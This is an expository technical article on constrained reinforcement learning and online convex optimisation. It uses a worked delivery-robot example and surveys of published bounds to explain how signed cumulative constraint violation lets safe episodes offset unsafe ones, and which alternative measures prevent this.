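# Error cancellation in cumulative constraint violation, and the measures that rule it out

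## Learning under constraints over many episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes how it acts to collect more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit on another quantity, called a cost. In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024), Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues mention self-driving cars that must avoid obstacles and bidders in advertising auctions who must not exhaust a budget. A learner that starts with no knowledge of its task will usually break its limit now and then, so researchers judge it by its total violation over many attempts. If attempts that stay below the limit count as negative violations, they offset the ones that exceed it, an effect that Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta call error cancellation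 in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020).

### The constrained problem

The standard model for such tasks is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. For example, a delivery robot in an office building is in some state at each step (its position, the parcels on board, the people nearby) and chooses an action, such as moving forward or waiting. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. One run of the robot is an episode, and it lasts H steps. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state and at each step.

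Every step also yields a reward and a cost, both between 0 and 1. Let the robot earn 1 for each parcel it delivers and incur a cost of 1 for each collision. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, and C(π) for the expected total cost. The constrained problem is then:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ b

Here b is the cost limit, say half a collision per run on average. The violation of a policy is v(π) = C(π) − b, which is positive when the policy is unsafe and negative when it is safer than required. There can be several constraints, each with its own limit, but one is enough to explain most of what follows. Some papers instead set a minimum on utility. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) requires an expected utility of at least c. Replacing each step's utility u by the cost 1 − u, and c by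 b = H − c, converts this to a cost limit.

Now suppose a run has H = 20 steps and the robot decides only once, at the start, whether to go through a crowded lobby or along a quiet service corridor. The following numbers are invented for convenience, with b = 0.5.

| Policy | Expected parcels, R | Expected collisions, C | Violation, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the lobby | 8 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Always the corridor | 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
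| Fair coin flip between them | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An MDP without constraints always has an optimal policy that involves no chance, but a constrained one may not. The robot's only safe deterministic choice is the corridor, which delivers 5 parcels, whereas the coin flip delivers 6.5 and uses up the collision allowance exactly. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through a similar two-state example and concludes that banning randomisation can reduce performance by as much as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. The post also concedes that random policies are hard to get accepted in practice, since a car or a website that acts at random raises questions of accountability. But insisting on determinism makes the problem harder to solve. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a given set of constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no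 known method does it quickly on every large problem.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a problem with m limits on long-run average cost never requires randomising in more than m states. If the only constraint is a collision limit, for example, the policy needs to randomise in at most one state.

### A price on cost

Most practical algorithms avoid handling the constraint directly and put a price on cost instead. The Lagrangian is the reward minus λ times the violation:

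L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ·v(π), with λ ≥ 0

λ is the multiplier, and for the robot its unit is parcels per collision. Once λ is fixed, the constraint disappears, and maximising L is an ordinary MDP that standard reinforcement learning can solve, with each step's reward reduced by λ times its cost. The remaining problem is to find the right λ. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual rule, which raises the multiplier after a period in which the policy missed its requirement and lowers it after one in which the policy exceeded it. In this report's notation, with a step size η, the new multiplier is λ + η·v(π), or zero if that is negative.

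The robot's Lagrangian value is 8 − 0.3λ for the lobby and 5 + 0.3λ for the corridor. The lobby's value is higher when λ is below 5, and the corridor's is higher when λ is above 5. At λ = 5 both values are 6.5, which equals the reward of the best safe policy.

This agreement is an instance of strong duality. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the maximum of L over policies is at least the reward of the best safe policy π*, because π* satisfies the constraint and so incurs no penalty. Strong duality means that the two are equal at the best multiplier, λ*. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this for the discounted version of the problem, in which later steps count for less, even though R(π) is not concave in the policy and non-concave problems often have a gap. The finite-horizon version has the same property. The proof describes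 a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. Reward and cost are linear in these frequencies, and any average of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable, so the problem is linear when written in terms of them. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a single true model of the environment, and Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a duality gap for the robust version, which guards against a range of possible transition probabilities. The gap in that example disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

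The margin in Slater's condition matters as much as its existence. The Slater gap, ρ, is the margin by which the safest policy beats the limit, that is, the largest value of b − C(π) over all policies. For the robot it is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A large gap keeps the best price low, and the proof takes two lines. Let π° be the safest policy. By strong duality,

R(π*) = max over π of L(π, λ*) ≥ L(π°, λ*) = R(π°) + λ*·ρ

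and therefore

λ* ≤ (R(π*) − R(π°)) / ρ ≤ H/ρ

The last step holds because no two policies can differ by more than H in reward. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) contains essentially this argument, and Efroni and colleagues derive the first inequality from general results on convex optimisation. In their paper, ρ denotes the ratio in the middle, not the gap. With the robot's numbers, the first bound is (6.5 − 5)/0.3 = 5, which is exact, while H/ρ is about 67. If the safest route still caused 0.49 collisions per run, the gap would fall to 0.01 and H/ρ would rise to 2,000.

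Algorithm designers use the bound to confine the multiplier to a finite interval. Müller and colleagues, for example, cap it at a value no smaller than H/ρ. Choosing the cap requires some knowledge of ρ, but *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) points out that one can compute ρ by ignoring the reward and finding the safest policy, which is an unconstrained problem.

Even the exact multiplier does not determine which policy to play. At λ = 5, the lobby, the corridor and every random mixture of the two have the same Lagrangian value, but some of these policies are unsafe. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a monitoring robot with three regions to cover. From the central region it can move to either outer one, and from an outer region it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and otherwise as much as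 possible in the centre. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at every step solves the task, with the robot spending a third of its time in each region. Yet no fixed weighting of the three goals guarantees that a learner ends up with a policy that meets the requirements, which is a serious problem for any algorithm that relies on multipliers alone.

### Learning while acting

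So far the robot's designer has known everything in the table. In online learning, the learner does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, and has to discover them over K episodes. Before episode k, it picks a policy π_k using the data so far. It follows that policy for H steps, observing only the states it visits and the reward and cost of each action it takes. It then updates its estimates and picks the next policy. The learner has no simulator to practice in, so any collisions during learning happen in the real building.

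How should the learner treat actions it has hardly tried? The simplest estimate of a reward or a cost is the empirical mean, the average of the values observed so far for that state and action. After two or three trials this mean may be far off, and a learner that took it at face value could abandon a good route after one unlucky run. Most of the algorithms in this field use optimistic estimates instead. They add a confidence bonus to the mean reward and subtract one from the mean cost, so that whatever the learner has rarely tried appears both lucrative and safe. Stradi and colleagues use a bonus for costs of this size, capped at 1:

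√(4·ln(K·S·A/δ) / N)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of episodes in which the learner has tried the state-action pair, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 50 states, 4 actions, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the bonus stays at its cap until a pair has about 70 visits and falls to 0.1 after about 7,000. Uncertainty about the transitions needs a further allowance, which one of Efroni and colleagues' algorithms includes in the same bonus.

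Efroni and colleagues subtract from the estimated cost so that, with high probability, the set of policies the learner considers safe includes the best safe policy in every episode. The low estimates also let in unsafe policies, and the learner finds out that they are unsafe only by playing them. An optimistic learner therefore breaks the limit early on by design, and theorists have to show that it does so less and less.

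Two quantities keep the score. The violation of episode k is v_k = C(π_k) − b. It concerns the expected cost of the policy and not the collisions that happened to occur: a run through the lobby may pass without incident, and v_k is still +0.3. The second quantity is regret, the reward shortfall against the best safe policy, added up over the episodes:

regret = Σ (R(π*) − R(π_k)), for k = 1 to K

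Efroni and colleagues remark that individual terms of this sum can be negative, because an unsafe policy may earn more than any safe one. The robot's regret rises by 1.5 parcels with each episode in the corridor and falls by 1.5 with each episode in the lobby.

No learner can keep these totals at zero from the first episode, so theorems concern how fast they grow with K. The average error per episode tends to zero if the total's growth is sublinear, meaning slower than K, but never improves if the total grows in proportion to K. Sublinear rates can still differ greatly. Over 10,000 episodes, a total of √K is 100, or 0.01 per episode, whereas a total of K^0.9 is almost 4,000, or 0.4 per episode. The square root is common because the confidence bonus shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits, and the sum of 1/√k over K episodes is roughly 2√K.

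Such results use the symbol Õ, which denotes an upper bound on growth that ignores constants and logarithmic factors. For instance, a regret of at most 7·√K·(ln K)² is Õ(√K). The notation makes algorithms easy to compare for very large K, but it can hide a constant so large that the bound is of little use for the number of runs a real robot will make. An average that tends to zero also doesn't, alone, show how many runs were unsafe, because positive and negative values of v_k can cancel.

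## How signed violation lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones

The simplest way to total a learner's violations is to add them up with their signs:

signed violation = Σ v_k = Σ (C(π_k) − b), for k = 1 to K

Many papers call this sum weak violation. The regret defined above is likewise signed, or weak. With several constraints, Efroni and colleagues compute one sum per constraint and take the largest, so extra caution about noise, for example, cannot make up for collisions. Within a single constraint, any safe episode can still offset any unsafe one.

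### A learner that alternates

Müller and colleagues point out that a learner can be unsafe in every other episode and still have zero regret in this sense. For example, again with invented numbers, the delivery robot might have a new task with H = 20 steps per run. Each step on which it passes too close to a person has a cost of 1, and the limit is b = 10. At every step the robot moves either fast or slowly. A fast step delivers 0.4 parcels on average and brings the robot too close to someone with probability 0.7. For a slow step, the figures are 0.2 and 0.3.

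| Policy | Expected reward, R | Expected cost, C | Violation, v | Reward shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless (always fast) | 8 | 14 | +4 | −2 |
| Cautious (always slow) | 4 | 6 | −4 | +2 |
| Even mix (a coin flip at each step) | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The even mix is the best safe policy because only more fast steps would raise its reward, and it already uses the whole cost allowance.

Now let a learner play the reckless policy in odd episodes and the cautious one in even episodes, for K = 1,000 episodes. Its totals are:

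signed violation = 500 × 4 + 500 × (−4) = 0

signed regret = 500 × (−2) + 500 × 2 = 0

A learner that played the best safe policy from the start would get the same two zeros. Yet the alternating learner exceeds the limit by 4 in each of 500 episodes, a total excess of 2,000, and it is no better at its task in the last episode than in the first. People in the building would notice the difference, because if the steps are independent, about 30% of the alternating learner's runs include 14 or more close passes, compared with about 6% of runs under the even mix.

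The errors cancel only because both totals, violation and regret, are signed. A learner that was cautious in all 1,000 episodes would have a signed violation of −4,000, but its regret of 2,000 would reveal its poor performance. The alternating learner avoids this regret because its reckless episodes earn 2 parcels more than any safe policy can, which offsets the shortfall of the cautious ones.

Efroni and colleagues' bounds hold after every episode up to K, not only at the end of learning, and this rules out some behaviour. If the robot were reckless for 500 episodes and then cautious for 500, its signed violation would reach 2,000 halfway through. In the opposite order, its signed regret would reach 1,000. But strict alternation stays well within these bounds, because the running violation never rises above 4 and the running regret never rises above 0.

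### A positive part in the wrong place

Some formulas look as if they prevent cancellation but don't. Write [x]₊ for the positive part of x, which is x itself when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, define constraint violation over K episodes as

[Σ v_k]₊

This formula takes the positive part after summing the signed violations, when they have already cancelled, so the alternating robot still scores 0. The robot would score 2,000 with the positive part inside the sum, Σ [v_k]₊. The outer positive part changes the result only when the whole sum is negative, as when it turns the always-cautious learner's −4,000 into 0.

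In their review of earlier work, Liu and colleagues mention a stricter metric that accumulates only positive violations. Their main results concern the policy that the algorithm returns after learning, for which a signed total can be enough. However, they warn in their introduction that unsafe actions during training could cause collisions or damage equipment, and a bound on [Σ v_k]₊ does not limit how often such actions occur. Their algorithm may behave better than the definition requires, since the policy it plays in each episode is already a mixture from many multiplier updates, but the violation bound does not imply this.

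A measure's name is not a reliable guide to whether safe rounds can offset unsafe ones, either. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses "cumulative constraint violation" for a measure that rules out this offsetting. Other papers use almost the same words for the plain signed sum, so readers have to check the formula.

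### Where the signed sum comes from

The signed sum was common in online convex optimisation before reinforcement learning researchers adopted it. In online convex optimisation, a learner chooses a point in each round, then sees a loss function and incurs the loss at that point. The points that satisfy the constraints form a convex set, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. The standard method takes a small step that reduces the loss, then projects the result onto the set by moving to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. When the constraints are complicated, finding that point is itself an optimisation problem that takes a lot of computation.

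Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, proposed skipping the projection onto the feasible set. They let the learner break the constraints in individual rounds and required only that the signed sum of violations be at most zero in the long run. They first showed that for any fixed penalty weight on violations, there are problems on which gradient descent has either regret or violation that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their method therefore adjusts the weight as violations accumulate, as a Lagrangian method does. Over K rounds, it has regret of order √K and violation of order K^(3/4).

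Their main motive was to save computation, but they also describe tasks that need only a long-run constraint. In some, the learner's only output is the average of all its decisions. If the constraint function is convex and the signed violations average to zero or less, this average decision satisfies the constraint. In others, the requirement is itself an average, such as a cap on a classifier's false positive rate.

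Budgets are the clearest case where offsetting is appropriate. Yu and Neely (2016), in *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and Finite Constraint Violations*, note that engineers often state energy and money constraints as long-run averages, and that advertisers set a budget for a whole period. Suppose the robot's cost were in euros, with an average allowance of 10 euros per run. The alternating learner would spend 14 and 6 euros in turn, or 10,000 euros over 1,000 runs, which is the expected spending of the even mix. The signed violation would correctly be 0. The sum of positive parts would count 2,000 euros of overspending, even though total spending equals the budget.

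Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, object that strictly safe rounds can cancel unsafe ones in the signed sum, but they call a bound on that sum useful when the constraint has to hold only on average. The sum becomes a problem when researchers apply it to harms that cannot be undone. In Müller and colleagues' example, a vehicle that has crashed into a wall gains nothing by driving overly safely in the next episode.

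### The telescoping argument

The signed sum also has a mathematical attraction. A learner that adjusts a multiplier in the usual way gets a bound on it almost for free. Start with λ_1 = 0 and update after each episode:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η·v_k)

A maximum is at least as large as either of its arguments, so λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + η·v_k. Rearranging gives

v_k ≤ (λ_{k+1} − λ_k) / η

Now add this up over all K episodes. On the right-hand side, every multiplier between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms drop out. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. What remains is

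Σ v_k ≤ (λ_{K+1} − λ_1) / η = λ_{K+1} / η

The signed violation is at most the final multiplier divided by the step size. Yu and Neely prove this inequality for a slightly different update. They call their version of the multiplier a virtual queue because its value resembles a backlog of violations that the learner has not yet offset.

If the final multiplier stays below some constant M and the step size is 1/√K, the signed violation is at most M·√K, which is sublinear. Slater's condition keeps the multiplier down. When λ is very large, cost matters far more than reward, so the learner picks a policy with a cost below the limit, which makes v_k negative and lowers λ. Yu and Neely make this precise by deriving a threshold above which the queue must shrink. The threshold is higher when the Slater gap ρ is smaller. With their choice of parameters, the signed violation stays below a constant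 however many rounds there are, while regret grows like √K. This answered Mahdavi and colleagues' question of whether a computationally efficient algorithm could improve on K^(3/4) for violation while keeping regret at √K.

Reinforcement learning adds two complications. First, the learner does not know v_k, so Efroni and colleagues update the multiplier with an optimistic estimate. The proof must then add the total estimation error, which grows only like √K. Second, some algorithms cap the multiplier. While the cap is in force, the inequality λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + η·v_k can fail, and the proof needs a longer argument. In both cases, the bound on the signed violation is still of order √K.

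### Why the argument fails for positive parts

Suppose the robot uses this rule with η = 0.05. In each episode it plays the policy with the higher Lagrangian value, which is 8 − 4λ for the reckless policy and 4 + 4λ for the cautious one. It is therefore reckless when λ is below 0.5 and cautious when λ is above 0.5. Each reckless episode raises λ by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and each cautious one lowers it by the same amount.

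| Episode | λ before | Policy | v_k | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Reckless | +4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Reckless | +4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Reckless | +4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Cautious | −4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | Reckless | +4 | 0.6 |

From here on the two policies alternate. After 1,000 episodes the robot has been reckless 501 times and cautious 499 times, and λ is 0.4. The signed violation is 2 × 4 = 8, which equals 0.4/0.05, as expected from the telescoping argument. The sum of the positive parts is 501 × 4 = 2,004.

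The argument does not count these 2,004 units because it depends only on the net change in λ. Over the whole run, λ rises by a total of 100.2 and falls by a total of 99.8. The positive parts correspond only to the rises, and they sum to 100.2/0.05 = 2,004. The final value of 0.4 does not limit how often λ rose and fell during the run. The single-episode inequality [v_k]₊ ≤ (λ_{k+1} − λ_k)/η fails in a cautious episode, where the left side is 0 and the right side is −4.

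Updating the multiplier with [v_k]₊ stops safe episodes from lowering it, and the telescoping sum then bounds the sum of the positive parts by λ_{K+1}/η. But λ can now only rise, and nothing keeps its final value small. The Slater argument needs a policy that beats the limit by some margin ρ > 0. A positive part is never below zero, so no policy can do this under the modified constraint. Its ρ is therefore 0, and the bound H/ρ on the best multiplier is infinite.

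Yuan and Lamperski ran into this obstacle. An algorithm that Yu and co-authors published in 2017 keeps both regret and signed violation at order √K. Yuan and Lamperski could not find a way to extend it to positive parts, and they observe that clipped constraints do not satisfy the Slater condition it requires. Their own method recomputes the multiplier each round from the current violation. Its regret is of order √K, but its bound on the sum of positive parts is of order K^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of 100. Their learner also has an easier task than the robot, because it knows the constraint functions in advance.

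### The question that Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta left open

Efroni and colleagues brought the problem into the study of constrained MDPs by analysing four algorithms. Two of them solve a linear program in every episode, and for these they proved bounds of order √K on the sums of positive parts. The other two adjust a Lagrange multiplier. In each episode, the dual algorithm computes the best policy for the current multiplier, while the primal-dual algorithm only takes a small step towards a better policy. For these two they proved √K bounds only on the signed sums. They note that a bound on the sum of positive parts implies the same bound on the signed sum, but not the reverse. They left open whether Lagrangian methods could have the stronger guarantee.

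The question mattered because people used the methods with the weaker guarantee. Efroni and colleagues expect linear programs to require too much computation to be practical when there are many states. They call the weaker guarantee an "important deficiency" of the methods in use and see it as a practical warning to algorithm designers.

Efroni and colleagues write that they believe the gap "is not an artifact of the analysis", so a better proof would not close it for the same algorithms. They attribute it to the known convergence bounds for dual projected gradient descent, the optimisation method on which their dual algorithm rests. They did not prove this, but the robot example supports it. The robot's rule is a dual algorithm with perfect knowledge of the environment, and every policy it plays has a violation of either +4 or −4. A smaller step size does not help. As long as the signed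 total is small compared with K, nearly half the episodes must be unsafe, so the sum of positive parts grows by about 2 per episode and no analysis can make it sublinear. In simulations of simple environments by Müller and colleagues, multiplier methods without regularisation also failed to achieve sublinear regret when the regret measure did not allow cancellation.

That did not rule out Lagrangian algorithms of a different design. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) proved a bound of order √K on the positive parts of the violations for a modified dual algorithm, and described the open problem as partly settled. Müller and colleagues (2024) gave the first affirmative answer for primal-dual algorithms.

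## Measures that do not allow cancellation

The sum of positive parts is one of several measures that prevent safe episodes from offsetting unsafe ones. Researchers also square the violations before adding them, count the unsafe episodes, record the largest violation, or forbid violations. A bound on one measure often implies a bound on another, though the implied bound can be much weaker.

### Definitions

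We can compare the alternating robot with a hasty robot over K = 1,000 episodes. The alternating robot is 4 above its limit of 10 in odd episodes and 4 below it in even ones. The hasty robot moves fast with probability 3/4 at every step, and its expected cost is 12 in every episode, which is 2 above the limit.

| Measure | Formula | Alternating robot | Hasty robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed violation | Σ v_k | 0 | 2,000 |
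| Strong violation | Σ [v_k]₊ | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Squared violation | Σ ([v_k]₊)² | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Episodes unsafe by 1 or more | number of k with v_k ≥ 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Episodes unsafe by 3 or more | number of k with v_k ≥ 3 | 500 | 0 |
| Peak violation | largest [v_k]₊ | 4 | 2 |
| Zero violation | v_k ≤ 0 for every k | fails | fails |

A robot that always played the even mix would score 0 on every numerical measure and pass the last test.

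The two robots have the same strong violation, because a plain sum does not distinguish many small excesses from fewer large ones. Squaring gives large excesses more weight, so the alternating robot scores twice as high as the hasty one. Under the counted measure, the hasty robot looks worse at a tolerance of ε = 1 and the alternating robot looks worse at ε = 3, where ε is the smallest excess that counts.

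*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses budget violation, a measure between signed and strong violation. It is the largest total of v_k over any run of consecutive episodes, or 0 if all such totals are negative. Within a run, safe episodes still offset unsafe ones. But a learner cannot use earlier safe episodes to offset later unsafe ones, since the run may start after the safe episodes. The alternating robot's budget violation is 4. For a battery that starts full and recharges from later savings, budget violation is the capacity needed to cover all overspending.

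Aggarwal also shows that budget violation is the highest value reached by a running balance that adds v_k after each episode and resets to 0 whenever it would turn negative. The multiplier rule from the previous section does the same calculation, scaled by the step size η. A bound on the multiplier throughout learning therefore limits budget violation as well as the signed sum. In the earlier table, the multiplier peaked at 0.6 with η = 0.05, so budget violation is 0.6/0.05 = 12, the total excess of the first three episodes. This is far below the strong violation of 2,004 in that run.

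### Several constraints

With several constraints, one can take the maximum before or after adding up the episodes. Müller and colleagues add up the positive parts for each constraint separately and then take the largest total:

max over i of Σ_k [v_{i,k}]₊

Here v_{i,k} is the violation of constraint i in episode k. Suppose the robot also has a noise limit. The robot exceeds the limit on close passes by 4 in odd episodes and the noise limit by 4 in even ones, and otherwise meets both limits exactly. The violations of each constraint total 2,000, so the strong violation, which is the maximum of the two totals, is 2,000. If we instead take the maximum over constraints in each episode and then sum, every episode contributes 4 and the result is 4,000.

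For m constraints, the second version is at most m times the first, because the largest positive part in an episode is at most the sum of all the positive parts. The choice between the versions therefore doesn't affect how fast a bound grows with K, but it does affect how many episodes may be unsafe. This robot breaks some limit in all 1,000 episodes, but breaks each limit in only 500. Yi and colleagues instead sum the Euclidean length of each episode's vector of positive parts, which also gives 4,000 here and is never more than m times the first version.

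Moving the maximum inside a signed sum does not always prevent cancellation. If the robot is 4 above one of the two limits and 4 below the other in each episode, the inner maximum is always 4, so nothing cancels. But if both violations are +4 in odd episodes and −4 in even ones, the inner maxima are too, and they sum to 0 over an even number of episodes.

### Converting one bound into another

Every episode that is unsafe by ε or more adds at least ε to the strong violation. If the strong violation is V, the number of such episodes, N_ε, therefore satisfies

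N_ε ≤ V/ε

Over K = 1,000,000 episodes with V = 1,000, at most 10,000 episodes, or 1%, can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. In this sense, as Müller and colleagues put it, a sublinear bound on strong violation guarantees low violation in most episodes. The guarantee weakens as the tolerance ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 100,000 episodes, and at ε = 0.001 it is all one million. A learner would reach that last bound, with V = 1,000, by exceeding its limit by 0.001 in every episode.

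A bound on the count also limits the sum. Episodes below the tolerance add less than ε each, and no episode can add more than H, so

V ≤ ε·K + H·N_ε

Together, the two inequalities imply that strong violation is sublinear exactly when, for every fixed ε > 0, the number of episodes unsafe by ε or more is sublinear. For the alternating robot, that number is K/2 for every ε up to 4.

Squared violation converts less well. Write S for the sum of squares. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the square roots of two sums of squares, gives

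V ≤ √(K·S)

If S is of order √K, this bound guarantees only that V is at most of order K^(3/4). Over 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants, S = 100 allows V to be as large as 1,000. No sharper conversion exists, because a learner that exceeds the limit by 0.1 in every episode has exactly S = 100 and V = 1,000. In the other direction, S is at most the largest violation times V. Yi and colleagues use this to argue that the plain sum, V, is the stricter measure whenever violations are bounded.

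The sum of squares S still limits the number of large violations. Each episode unsafe by ε or more adds at least ε² to S, so N_ε ≤ S/ε². With S = 100, at most 400 of the 10,000 episodes can be unsafe by 0.5 or more. The bound from V = 1,000 alone is 2,000.

None of the sums gives a useful limit on the peak if the sum grows with K. Even a constant total is not enough. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) notes that a learner with constant cumulative violation can still miss a transmission deadline in some time slot. For example, a strong violation of at most 4 leaves room for one fully reckless run at any time.

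Yuan and Lamperski therefore prove a separate bound for each round. If there is one smooth constraint, the run is long enough and the starting point already satisfies the bound, the violation in every round is at most of order K^(−1/6), or about 0.1 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. Summed over all K rounds, this gives a total of order K^(5/6), which is worse than the K^(3/4) they get from squares, so neither bound makes the other redundant. For several constraint functions g_i, they apply the method to log Σ exp(g_i), a smooth function that is never below the largest g_i.

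### What strong violation implies about reward

Regret also has a strong version, which sums only the positive parts of the reward shortfall. Müller and colleagues bound both strong regret and strong violation. Strong duality links the two, as derived below for one constraint.

At the best multiplier λ*, no policy has a Lagrangian value above R(π*), the reward of the best safe policy. For the policy of episode k this means

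R(π_k) − λ*·v_k ≤ R(π*)

and therefore

R(π_k) − R(π*) ≤ λ*·v_k ≤ λ*·[v_k]₊

So a policy can earn more than the best safe one only by exceeding the limit, and it gains at most λ* for each unit of excess. Signed regret subtracts these gains from the shortfalls of other episodes, while strong regret leaves them out. The difference between the two is the sum of the gains, which gives

strong regret ≤ signed regret + λ*·(strong violation)

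For the alternating robot, λ* is 0.5, the multiplier at which the reckless and cautious policies have equal Lagrangian values. Each cautious episode falls short by 2 parcels, so the strong regret is 500 × 2 = 1,000. The right-hand side is 0 + 0.5 × 2,000, which is also 1,000.

With several constraints, the last term becomes the sum of each multiplier times the strong violation of its constraint. The earlier argument for the bound H/ρ also applies to the sum of the multipliers, so this term is at most H/ρ times the largest strong violation. This bound can be loose. For the robot, H/ρ is 20/4 = 5, and the bound on strong regret would be 10,000 instead of 1,000. The bound gets larger as the Slater gap ρ shrinks, but its growth with K does not change. An algorithm with signed regret and strong violation of order √K therefore also has strong regret of order √K.

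Müller and colleagues remark that in practice one might require the strong measure only for violations and accept signed regret, but that this relaxation would not improve their theoretical results. The inequality suggests why, since a bound on strong violation already provides most of what is needed to bound strong regret.

The link also runs the other way if there is one constraint and λ* is positive. When v_k is negative, the inequality R(π_k) − R(π*) ≤ λ*·v_k says that the policy loses at least λ* of reward for each unit of unneeded caution. The caution available to offset violations is therefore limited, and

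strong violation ≤ signed violation + (strong regret)/λ*

The example again gives equality, with 0 + 1,000/0.5 = 2,000. This bound disappears when λ* = 0, because meeting the limit then requires no loss of reward. A learner could alternate between a safe and an unsafe policy with equal rewards and have no regret. The bound can also fail with several constraints, since an excess on one constraint may offset caution on another within the same episode.

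### Known, fixed constraints

Theorists used most of these measures in online convex optimisation before applying them to constrained MDPs. In the earliest work, the learner knows a fixed constraint function in advance and accepts some violation only to avoid projections that take a lot of computation. The table shows how each bound grows with the number of rounds K, ignoring constants.

| Work | Regret | Signed violation | Squared violation | Strong violation |
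|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | √K | K^(3/4) | none | none |
| Yu and Neely, with a Slater gap | √K | constant | none | none |
| Yuan and Lamperski | √K | K^(3/4) | √K | K^(3/4) |
| Yi and colleagues | √K | K^(1/4) | K^(1/4) | K^(1/4) |

Mahdavi and colleagues also have a version that they describe as free of violations. It tightens the constraint by a small margin γ, so the learner aims for g(x) ≤ −γ instead of g(x) ≤ 0, and its regret grows like K^(3/4). But "without violation" means only that the signed sum ends at zero or below, which is also true of the alternating robot.

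The algorithm of Yi and colleagues uses a multiplier q that can never fall, because each round adds γ·[v_k]₊ to it. Here γ is a large weight, no longer a margin. The strong violation is the final q divided by γ. The proof uses the fact that breaking the constraint can reduce the loss by at most a constant in any round to show that q² grows no faster than K, so q is at most of order √K. With γ of order K^(1/4), the strong violation is at most of order √K/K^(1/4) = K^(1/4).

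A larger weight reduces the violation further but increases regret. In general, for a parameter c between 0 and 1, their regret is of order K^c or K^(1−c), whichever is larger, and their strong violation is of order K^((1−c)/2). At c = 0.8, violation grows like K^0.1 but regret like K^0.8.

Regret and strong violation can be much smaller when every loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed quadratic. In this case, Yuan and Lamperski obtain regret of order log K and strong violation of order √(K·log K). Yi and colleagues match this regret and reduce the strong violation to order log K.

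Cancellation is visible in some experiments and nearly absent in others. In a toy problem by Yuan and Lamperski, the decisions of Mahdavi and colleagues' algorithm oscillate around the constraint boundary, while those of the clipped method follow it closely. Yi and colleagues ran six algorithms on linear problems with 5,000 rounds and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. Their own two algorithms had the lowest strong violation. A method by Yu and Neely was only slightly worse even though its theory covers only the signed sum, so an algorithm without a strong guarantee may still behave well on a given problem.

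### Constraints that the learner sees too late

When an adversary picks a new constraint in every round and reveals it only after the learner has acted, the learner cannot avoid all violations by projecting. Theorists compare the learner's losses with those of the best fixed action that satisfies the constraints of every round. They use this strict benchmark because of an impossibility result by Mannor and co-authors, which *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) recounts. If the benchmark has to satisfy the constraint only over the whole period, no learner can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation.

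In *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Distributed Online Constrained Convex Optimization*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) proved √K regret and strong violation of order K^(3/4) for a network of agents that each see only part of the loss and of the constraint. They take the positive part for each agent and each round before averaging, so slack at one agent or in one round cannot offset a violation elsewhere. Guo and co-authors reached the same pair of rates in 2022 for a single learner, but their method solves a convex optimisation problem in every round. In 2024, Sinha and Vaze lowered the violation to √K·log K with a much simpler method, which combines the current loss and the violation so far into one loss function and takes gradient steps on it.

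Sinha and Vaze's learner has to know K in advance, and after k rounds its violation may already be near the bound for all K rounds. The 2025 anytime algorithms keep violation at order √k, up to logarithmic factors, after every round k. In a run of 10,000 rounds, this lowers the bound on violation after the first 100 rounds from about 100 to about 10. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) returns to the multiplier approach. Its analysis needs no Slater gap, so its algorithm can use positive parts in the multiplier update and still achieve nearly optimal rates against an adversary.

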